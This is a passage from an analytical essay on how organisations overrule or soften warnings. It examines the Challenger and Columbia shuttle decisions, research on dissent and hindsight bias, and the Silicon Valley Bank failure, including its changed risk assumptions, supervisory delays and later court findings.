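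NASA's managers reasonably replied that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so perhaps temperature wasn't the cause. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break to confer privately, which lasted about 30 minutes.

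About ten engineers and four senior managers took part. Jerald Mason, the most senior, said that they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the grease. Both gave up when they saw that they weren't getting through. The managers had some evidence on their side, including tests in which rings with an eighth of an inch cut out of them had still sealed. But by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers made the decision themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

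Lund had changed his position within about an hour, and he tried to explain why to the Commission. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, Lund said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. This mattered so much because the evidence was too thin to show either that the seals would work at 26°F or that they would fail, so whether the launch went ahead depended on which of the two had to be proved. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints did hold in the cold, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

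Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* repeats the common view that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. They had better data than they used. The managers had compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and had left out the flights with no damage. The Rogers Commission put those back in. O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

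(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033

or about one in 300. This flatters the case a little, because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. Still, neither Thiokol nor NASA had done the analysis.

Thiokol's managers heard the engineers out before overruling them. Boisjoly told the Commission that managers were entitled to take an engineer's advice and decide against it, and he never claimed that these managers had exceeded their authority. Up to this point, Thiokol had not hidden the engineers' view from NASA's booster managers, who had heard it directly.

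The suppression began at about 11:30 p.m., when Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships. He did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich's superior, Jesse Moore, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not learn of Thiokol's objection either. Mulloy defended this by saying that the booster project had resolved the issue without breaking any launch rule, and that projects resolve many problems without reporting them to higher management. The head of Marshall, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been worried and that everyone now agreed. When Challenger launched, the air was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, according to findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

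### Did the managers know?

Vaughan (1996), a sociologist, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that NASA had gone through a "normalisation of deviance", in which people repeatedly see signs that something is wrong, find an explanation each time, and come to regard the signs as acceptable. On this view, nobody knowingly hid a danger, because the people responsible no longer saw one. Vaughan rejected the explanation that Challenger managers knew the danger and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this kind of explanation the amoral-calculator model, in which decision-makers break a rule when the expected gain outweighs the likely penalty.

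The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring, and the shuttle came home safely. By 1984 engineers had calculated that the damage could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the damage acceptable on a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, accepted that an inadequate leak test had caused the damage, and then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

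Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to worry less about the next flight. People who play Russian roulette know the gun is loaded, but according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that nobody at NASA was knowingly gambling, and that actions seen as rule violations had followed the rules.

There is good evidence for Vaughan's reading. The Rogers Commission thought neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had believed the O-ring risk was critical. Marshall's managers argued their case in front of dozens of witnesses and asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had thought the shuttle might explode. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings in what the Commission considered enough detail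 to require a fix before the next flight. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with the shuttle flying in normal weather.

Other evidence is harder to explain as an honest change in what looked normal. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis noted that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The one-page version for headquarters left out temperature and called the risk acceptable, partly because there was a backup ring, which Marshall had officially stopped counting on in 1982. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life". Another Thiokol engineer opened an October report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

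*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. The amoral-calculator model applies only if they had known, and most of the evidence supports only the lesser but still serious charge that they should have known. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan's account makes the disaster look inevitable and the people involved like parts of a machine. The objection has some force, since Mulloy could have added one sentence to the call with Aldrich. But suppression in the broad sense requires no intent, so the managers at Marshall may have suppressed the finding even if Vaughan is right about what they believed.

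### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three separate requests for military photographs of the wing in orbit, made by engineers who had seen the strike on film and by their colleagues. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, but did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

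The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase nobody had defined. They wanted photographs to find out whether the damage was serious, but could not get them without first showing that it was. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it, to avoid bypassing the chain of command.

Ham reportedly refused the pictures because she thought nothing could be done even if they showed damage. But Rocha had already listed some ways of flying the re-entry differently, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Ham's refusal is harder to defend than the Thiokol managers' decision to overrule a conclusion, because it denied the engineers evidence that might have produced one and so kept their case weak.

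The engineers also stopped objecting. They estimated the damage with a model validated only on debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia, and concluded that the shuttle could land safely. Rocha accepted this. According to the board's full report, a manager asked a group of engineers on 27 January whether they all agreed, and they did, though most still wanted the photographs. Columbia broke up on re-entry five days later, killing its crew of seven. In a new preface, Vaughan describes the decision-making as similar to that in the Challenger case. The board also blamed the organisation, but added that individuals remain responsible for their actions, as Spaceflight Now reported.

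### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

When Ham's team discussed the foam on 24 January, nobody asked for or offered a minority view. One possible remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group whatever their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested how well this works.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive, and saw arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the researchers had written. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate used the same arguments as the sincere dissenter. Participants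 then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted these and sorted them into original ideas and paraphrases of other people's. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to find more support for what they already believed.

Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three. So even a person who believes the unpopular view seems to lose some influence by presenting it as an assignment. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate,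 and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and says that a lone dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

These results concern the thoughts and solutions of people in a laboratory, who had no launch deadline. Thiokol had two sincere, well-informed dissenters in the room, but their dissent didn't change the outcome, partly because the managers made the final decision without them. Dissent can improve a group's thinking only if the people who decide have to keep dealing with the dissenter.

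### When overruling amounts to suppression

The argument that an overruled objection shows suppression goes roughly like this:

1. A qualified insider told the decision-makers that going ahead was dangerous.
2. They went ahead, and the danger proved real.
3. People who take a sound warning seriously don't go ahead unless something other than the evidence, such as a deadline or an important customer, matters more to them.
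4. Letting a deadline or a customer outweigh a sound warning is a way of suppressing it.
5. So they suppressed the warning.

Challenger is a weak basis for a general argument about overruled dissent, although nobody disputes the basic facts and the Commission did conclude that Thiokol changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The argument assumes that the warning looked as sound before the launch as it does now, and hindsight bias makes that hard to judge. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had been told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than people who had been told nothing, even when asked to judge as if they did not know it.

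Thomas told the Commission that NASA would not have launched if the launch team had known about the 53°F recommendation, but this testimony came after seven people had died and may reflect hindsight. Hardy's statement that he would not launch against the contractor's advice is better evidence, because he made it the night before the launch.

Many serious warnings also prove wrong. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA went ahead, and the Commission found that the ice had not caused the accident. Few people would remember Rockwell's warning or the one about the O-rings if the O-rings had held.

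Suppose that one in 50 objections of this kind is right, and that waiting would remove the danger. A manager who overrules all of them will be right 98% of the time, but whether this is reasonable depends on the cost of waiting. If a delay costs *C* and a disaster costs *L*, it is worth waiting when the chance that the objection is right exceeds *C*/*L*. Say that a disaster costs $3 billion. If waiting until the afternoon costs $1 million, the manager should clearly wait, because any chance above one in 3,000 is enough. If waiting until April costs $300 million, the chance would have to exceed one in ten, so the manager should launch. These figures are invented, but Thiokol and Mulloy did have delays of different lengths in mind. Early in the evening Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was thinking about a permanent 53°F rule, and remarked that it might prevent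 a launch until April.

Somebody has to make the final decision, since the shuttle would never have flown if every engineer could veto a launch. An investigator therefore needs more evidence than an objection followed by a disaster. The most useful evidence is a record made before anyone knew the outcome. The table shows what that record should contain and what NASA and its contractors had.

| What the record should contain | Challenger | Columbia |
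|---|---|---|
| The objection in the objector's own words, and what they want done | Thiokol faxed its charts and the 53°F recommendation to NASA | Rocha's first email asked for photographs; Rocha never sent the stronger one |
| An answer to the objector's evidence | Mulloy and Hardy answered aloud; Kilminster's fax gave reasons for launching | The engineers heard only that the programme did not want pictures |
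| What would change the decision, and who has to prove it | Nobody said, and the burden moved to the engineers during the call | A "mandatory need", which nobody defined |
| Who decided, and which superiors knew of the objection | Kilminster signed for Thiokol; Aldrich and Moore did not know | The minutes for 24 January omit the foam strike |

Formal dissent procedures, such as the one NASA now has, can produce much of this record. It should also include objections that proved wrong, because an investigator who sees only the warnings that came before disasters can't tell whether managers ignored unusually good advice or had no way to distinguish it from mistaken warnings. A full record would also let the investigator check whether managers demanded more proof from people who wanted to delay than from people who wanted to go ahead. But a good record doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning,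 as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found.

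## Silicon Valley Bank: warnings recorded but not acted on

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers tried to withdraw about a quarter of their deposits. It was the third-largest bank failure in US history. For most of the two years to October 2022, the bank's own calculations had shown it taking more interest rate risk than its rules allowed. When it failed, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 31 unresolved findings against it.

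Much of the public evidence comes from the Fed itself, which published a review seven weeks after the bank failed (Federal Reserve, 2023). In the cover letter, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and admitted that the Fed's supervisors had not been forceful enough.

### Cheap deposits and long bonds

Most of the bank's customers were young companies that depended on money from investors. When investors put large sums into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited the money at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's assets grew 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, against 29% for the whole industry, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

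Customers could withdraw these deposits at any time. US deposit insurance generally covers only the first $250,000 that a customer keeps at a bank, so a start-up whose payroll money exceeded that limit had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. At the end of 2022, about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits by value were uninsured, compared with 41% at similar large banks.

The bank lent out only about a third of its assets. It put more than half into bonds, mostly mortgage-backed bonds issued by the government or its agencies. These were very unlikely to default, but many paid a low fixed rate for ten years or more, and a bond paying 1.5% loses value when new bonds pay 4%.

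A bond's duration measures how much value it loses when interest rates rise. If the duration is six years, a rise of one percentage point cuts the bond's value by roughly 6%. The bank planned to hold about $91 billion of its bonds until they matured, and these had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-point rise would cut their value by about $5.6 billion. The bank's equity, which is what would be left for shareholders after it paid everyone else, was only $15.5 billion. Interest rates then rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Long-term rates, which matter more for these bonds, rose less. By the end of the year, the bonds were worth $15.1 billion less than the bank's accounts showed.

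The accounts were legal. A bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures can record it at cost and disclose its market value separately. But if the bank sells some of these bonds, it generally has to record all of them at market value. Silicon Valley Bank therefore couldn't sell even a few without recording the loss on all of them. It could wait for the bonds to pay out in full unless customers withdrew their money, which would force it to sell.

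### How to shrink a risk without touching it

Banks measure interest rate risk in two main ways. Net interest income is the interest a bank receives minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year. The economic value of equity, or EVE, is today's value of everything the bank will receive minus today's value of everything it will pay. The bank recalculates EVE with interest rates, say, two percentage points higher, and the change shows how exposed it is. EVE captures losses on a ten-year bond that may hardly affect next year's income.

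Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of 5, and deposits of 90 with a duration of 1, so its equity is 10. Rates rise by two points:

Fall in the value of assets: 100 × 5 × 2% = 10

Fall in the value of deposits: 90 × 1 × 2% = 1.8

Fall in equity: 10 − 1.8 = 8.2

A deposit has a duration even though the customer can take it out tomorrow, because most customers don't. Someone who leaves money in an account that pays nothing, while the market pays 4%, is lending to the bank very cheaply, and the longer they do this, the less the deposit costs the bank. So the bank needs to know how long its customers will stay, which it can only estimate.

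Now suppose that the bank's rules allow a two-point rise to cost it no more than 3. At 8.2 it is far over the limit. It could sell some long bonds, or buy hedges, which are contracts that pay out when rates rise, but either would probably reduce its income. Or it could commission a study of its customers, which concludes that the deposits have a duration of 4 instead of 1:

Fall in the value of deposits: 90 × 4 × 2% = 7.2

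Fall in equity: 10 − 7.2 = 2.8

The bank is now within its limit, though it hasn't sold or hedged anything. If the study is right, the bank was always in less danger than it thought, but if the study is wrong, the bank is in as much danger as before and no longer has a breached limit to warn it.

The estimate is also most likely to be wrong when the bank most depends on it. If all the customers want their money at once, the bank owes them the full 90, however long it expected them to stay. Its assets have lost 10, so its equity is gone. Silicon Valley Bank was close to this position at the end of 2022, with $15.1 billion of unrecorded losses and $15.5 billion of equity.

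### What the bank changed in 2022

By April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had been over its EVE limits for most of the time since September 2020. That month it did roughly what the invented bank did and lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. Its measured risk fell. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the most detailed chapter of the review, calls the change poorly supported. Deposits had nearly doubled during 2021, so the bank had little history to show how long the new money would stay. Quickly rising rates also tend to make customers move their money sooner. Customers did move cash into accounts that paid interest, and the bank was soon over its limits again.

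Meanwhile the bank was adding to its actual risk. In March 2022 it began removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and by July it had removed them all. Management saw signs of a coming recession, which would probably bring rates down, and the hedges would have held back income if rates fell. Removing them also let the bank take an immediate profit. But the bank's income model wrongly showed it gaining from higher rates. By the autumn the model was predicting a rise in net interest income while the real figure fell.

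The bank treated its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay customers cash on demand, in much the same way. From 1 July 2022, federal rules required it to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, as simulated in its own stress test. At the end of August, it failed the test by about $18 billion. In September, its shortfall over a simulated 90 days was about $23 billion. Management and supervisors both described the 30-day gap as an "operational shortfall", because the bank owned plenty of bonds and lacked only the arrangements to turn them into cash quickly, though it would have needed that cash to pay customers making withdrawals.

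In October management changed the test's assumptions. Under the test, the changes reduced the cash the bank needed over 30 days by about $8 billion for undrawn loans and $5 billion for payments during the day, together nearly three-quarters of the August gap. The reviewers couldn't establish why management made the changes, but noted that the shortfalls were severe at the time. The test also assumed that many customers would wait more than 30 days before leaving. An analysis of that assumption found that, in the worst case, customers could withdraw another $27 billion in the first month.

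Management was also borrowing more and trying to arrange new sources of cash, and in November it gave the board a plan to restructure the balance sheet. By then management understood that the problem was real but was moving slowly.

For most of this period the bank had no chief risk officer, the executive who is supposed to challenge decisions like these. Laura Izurieta left the post in April 2022, and the bank took until December to fill it. A committee of risk officers, many of them new, filled in. The vacancy mattered because during it the bank removed its last hedges and changed the stress test. The evidence suggests that the bank did not get rid of Izurieta for repeatedly giving warnings. The bank and its supervisors had both concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience for a bank of that size, and a federal judge later found that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" the role.

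### Who was told

The board of directors set the bank's main risk limits, which included net interest income but not economic value of equity (EVE). Reports that the bank was over its EVE limits went to the board's risk committee, but the Fed's reviewers found no evidence that they reached the full board. Internal auditors had reported faults in the interest rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them fixed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

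Executives' bonuses depended on the bank's profits and share price, with almost no adjustment for risk. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that the directors who set executives' pay knew the bank's risk management was weak, but decided not to cut bonuses because they feared executives would leave. The bank paid some of its 2022 bonuses on the day it failed. Unlike the manager in Levitt and Snyder's model, these executives didn't need to hide the problem to keep their bonuses, because the directors who set their pay already knew about it and paid them anyway.

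Investors learned less than the directors did. For ten years the bank had voluntarily published its EVE figures in its annual report. Bloomberg Law found that the report published on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed, omitted them without explanation. Dane Dowell, an audit consultant and former inspector for the US audit regulator, told Bloomberg Law that nobody drops a figure at random after ten years.

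Still, the omission probably made only a modest difference. *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, points out that most US banks' disclosures also focused on earnings. Silicon Valley Bank continued to disclose the market value of its bonds, from which anyone could work out the $15.1 billion loss. Some investors had been betting against its shares since April 2022, and the Financial Times wrote about its bond portfolio in February 2023. Yet on 1 March, 12 of the 24 analysts whose ratings the Fed's reviewers counted recommended buying the shares, and only one recommended selling.

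The Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) concluded that, hours before the run began, the bank's auditor, KPMG, signed a letter containing outdated financial data to support the emergency fundraising. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that gaps in federal oversight of banks' disclosures may leave investors exposed, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Flags Gaps in Bank Disclosure Oversight* (2026).

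### The run

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares. Customers took this as a sign of distress. On the same day Silvergate, another Californian bank, said it was closing down. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers shared investors and belonged to the same networks, so news of the trouble spread quickly. On 9 March they asked to withdraw about $42 billion, more in one day than the worst case would have added to withdrawals over a whole month. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed it that morning. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, first estimated its loss at $20 billion and later at about $16.1 billion.

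A bank in this position can normally borrow from the Fed's discount window, an emergency lending facility, by pledging its bonds as security. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged few bonds, had never run a test transaction, and could not transfer the rest in time. Supervisors had told the bank in writing on 2 November 2021 that its emergency funding plan was unrealistic and that it had not tested its sources of cash properly, and that finding was still open sixteen months later. Better preparation might not have saved the bank from withdrawals on such a scale, but it would have given it more time.

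### Supervisors who waited for more evidence

Bad news also had to travel upwards among the bank's supervisors. Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the Fed's 12 regional banks, did most of the supervisory work alongside the Californian regulator. Staff of the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington took part in the important decisions. When examiners found a fault, they could issue a formal finding that required the bank to fix it, either immediately or within a reasonable time.

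The 31 open findings listed in the Federal Reserve review are weaker evidence that examiners foresaw the disaster than their number suggests. About half concerned computer security, data, software and suppliers, while six concerned liquidity. Only one was about interest rate risk, and it was less than four months old when the bank failed. In testimony that the House Oversight Committee (2023) published, one witness argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting, and that they needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed to be tougher. The list gives this argument some support. A bank with 31 things to fix may also concentrate on the ones that are easiest to close.

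But the examiners did know about the core risks, as the table shows. It uses dates and figures from the Fed's review.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | The bank was over its EVE limits | Issued no formal finding |
| November 2021 | Its liquidity planning had basic weaknesses | Issued six findings, but postponed a downgrade |
| January 2022 | It wanted to assume a longer duration for its deposits | Recorded no concern |
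| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings, and downgraded it in August |
| August 2022 | It was failing its own liquidity test | Told it that its liquidity buffer was sufficient |
| November 2022 | Its income model was unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
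| February 2023 | Banks with large unrecorded losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Board of Governors, and planned staff training |

Anyone who saw only the bank's ratings would have missed much of this. Supervisors rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. Until August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had an overall rating of 2, "satisfactory", and a 1, "strong", for liquidity. In March 2019 examiners wrote that "significant efforts are still needed" on risk management, but gave management a 2. They gave it another 2 in April 2020, in a letter that described the bank's risk department as immature and lacking authority. These ratings count as softening only if the examiners privately thought the bank deserved worse, and it is unclear whether they did. They seem to have taken strong profits and the absence of losses so far as evidence that the weaknesses weren't serious, much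 as NASA's managers had been reassured by each shuttle that returned safely.

Supervisors then found it hard to reverse a good rating. In 2021 the bank became large enough to move to a bigger and more experienced supervisory team, which was considering a downgrade by the autumn. The old team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, so the new team got permission to postpone that year's rating and gather more evidence. It downgraded the bank in August 2022. The downgrade should normally have led to an informal enforcement action, a written agreement about what the bank had to fix, but the agreement was still in draft when the bank failed. The team had also put off a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

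Staff who spoke to the Fed's reviewers repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher standard of proof, and to show that they had treated banks fairly. No written policy required this, but staff had picked it up from internal discussions and their superiors' behavior. In 2021, for example, supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they felt policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Some senior officials had also worried that supervisors would apply the rules for large banks before the bank was officially large. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters were unsafe.

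Besides this pressure, there were too few examiners. Between 2016 and 2022, US banks' assets grew by 37%, while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3%. In the years before the bank changed supervisory teams, a single examiner covered its interest rate risk and investments, and sometimes its liquidity as well, in two or three weeks. The Board staff in Washington who took part in decisions about the bank also graded the San Francisco Fed's performance, which gave San Francisco a reason to defer to them. For 2022, they rated its supervision of large banks "strong".

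The delays mattered more because supervisory letters are confidential, so outsiders couldn't see the warnings and depositors had to rely on supervisors to act on them. The secrecy has a sound reason, since publishing a bad rating could start the run that supervisors want to prevent. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* explains that the Board released these letters because of the exceptional public interest after the failure.

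### The Fed reviews itself

The inspector general's report, published in September 2023, broadly agrees with the Fed's own review. It found that supervision hadn't kept pace as the bank grew, that the Fed had managed the change of teams badly, and that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising rates would affect the bonds. It puts more weight than the Fed's review does on how supervisors planned their work, and notes that supervisors of large banks tended to concentrate on risk management procedures. A team with that focus can document in great detail a bank's poor process for measuring losses without asking how big the losses are.

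The inspector general thought that both management and supervisors seemed to assume that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank. Yet in March 2019 the Fed and the Californian regulator had jointly examined the bank and described its funding as concentrated and potentially volatile at short notice. Supervisors therefore already had a recorded reason for doubt when the bank told them in January 2022 that it wanted to assume a longer duration for its deposits.

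The Fed was investigating its own conduct in the April 2023 review, which is a reason for suspicion. The review is quite harsh, which counts in its favour. But Barr had been in the job only since July 2022, and the review put part of the blame on a policy shift under an earlier vice chair, Randal Quarles. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, soon called for an outside investigation to "eliminate the doubts that may naturally accompany any self-assessment", according to Reg Report's *Regulators need to take fresh look at recent bank failures* (2023). In June 2023 she added that the other governors had not reviewed Barr's report before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*.

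Bowman later became vice chair for supervision and hired a consultancy, Starling, for a new review. Bowman announced the first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed the delays on confusion about who had authority to decide and on a long-standing culture of risk aversion, in which staff were reluctant to act unless they were certain of being right. Starling also found that neither the looser rules that followed a 2018 law nor directives from the former vice chair had caused the delays, which contradicts the 2023 review. It disputed the common belief that social media set off the run, because 96% of the online discussion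 came after failure was inevitable.

The new review isn't clearly more independent than the old one. In a letter to Bowman, senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) described Starling as apparently "deeply connected" to Quarles, and noted that Bowman had voted for the 2019 deregulation he designed. In July a further letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the inspector general to examine whether the review wasted public money. Barr's review blamed a policy he had inherited, while Bowman's cleared one she had voted for. That doesn't show that either review is wrong, but it is a good reason to put most trust in what they agree on. Both found that supervisors had enough information to act sooner but waited for more.

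Why supervisors didn't act on the warnings is disputed, and the best evidence may be a 2011 study by the inspector general, which predates both reviews. It examined 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found, as quoted in the Federal Reserve review, that many examiners "identified key safety and soundness risks" but did not take sufficient action in time. Those failures came years before the policy shift that Barr's review blamed, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. But it could still have made an existing habit worse, and the staff interviewed in 2023 thought it had. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's conclusions about pressure from the shift both its most interesting and its "most nebulous". That seems right, since nobody can say which decision would have gone differently without that pressure.

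### The cases in court

Two lawsuits have tested the bank's side of the story. In one, filed in January 2025, the FDIC sued Gregory Becker, the former chief executive, Daniel Beck, the former chief financial officer, and more than a dozen other former officers and directors. In the latest reported step, on 23 October 2025, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The ruling found the FDIC's allegations sufficient for the case to proceed but did not decide whether they are true.

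The other case has gone to trial. SVB Financial Trust, the successor to the bank's parent company, sought from the FDIC the $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that, because the parent had helped the bank's officers mismanage the bank. On 28 August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman sided with the FDIC. According to Legge's summary of the 206-page opinion, *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*, she found that the officers had breached their duties of care and loyalty, and had bought more long-dated bonds knowing that this would take the bank further over its EVE limits.

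The officers said they had doubted the accuracy of the EVE model. The judge called these doubts "unfounded" and treated them as an excuse for ignoring the risk of rising rates. The judge also did not accept that the officers had relied on outside advisers. The officers had repeatedly acted against the advisers' recommendations, and the judge inferred that they had hired the advisers to make their own decisions look legitimate.

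The judge's findings are stronger evidence than the Fed's review, because the judge had no record of their own to defend and both sides could challenge the witnesses. The trust can still appeal, though. The officers were not defendants, and the judge applied an ordinary negligence standard to them. The judge also found that the FDIC had not met the higher standard of evidence for proving a "willful act" that "violates conscience".

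### Suppression, judgement or mismanagement

The case for calling the new deposit assumption a defensible judgement is stronger than it first looks. Every bank has to guess how long its customers will keep their deposits. SVB had a consultant's study and told its supervisors about the plan three months in advance, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the change. If the guess had been right, the EVE warnings would have been false alarms, and selling bonds in response would have been an expensive mistake.

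But the evidence for the guess was poor. The bank had little history with its new deposits and had never checked its model's past predictions against what happened. It also changed the assumption while it was over a limit that the change would help it meet. Six months later, after failing its liquidity test, it made a similar change to that test. One such change could be a coincidence, but the second makes it much harder to give the bank the benefit of the doubt. Its risk department should have objected, but according to the Fed's reviewers it tended to collaborate with the people it was supposed to challenge.

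A bank that honestly believes in a new assumption can easily show this by reporting results under both the old and new assumptions until the new one has proved accurate. The directors of the invented bank would then see 8.2 and 2.8 on the same page and know that the whole improvement came from a guess about customers. They could still choose to accept the guess.

None of this explains most of the losses, however. The judge accepted an estimate that the bank lost at least $4.52 billion because of imprudent investment. The estimate rested on $32.7 billion of additional long-dated bonds that the bank bought in the first three quarters of 2021, when it was already over its EVE limits. It bought them at least six months before it changed the deposit assumption, so the change can't have misled anyone into buying them. The bank lost about another $636 million by keeping bonds after removing their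 hedges. The officers who made these decisions had the warnings and chose short-term profit, so Barr's word "mismanagement" is accurate for the largest losses.

It is harder to say that the bank suppressed the finding. The judge found that the board's finance, risk and pay committees knew about the EVE breaches, though the full board may not have. Supervisors also knew. The clearest case of suppression, in the broad sense, is the annual report. The bank removed a risk measure that investors had used for a decade, at a time when it would have looked very bad, though anyone who looked could still find the losses on the bonds. The new assumptions also made the danger look smaller to people who relied on the bank's reports. That was softening if the managers didn't believe the new numbers, and the judge's findings suggest that they had little reason to believe them.

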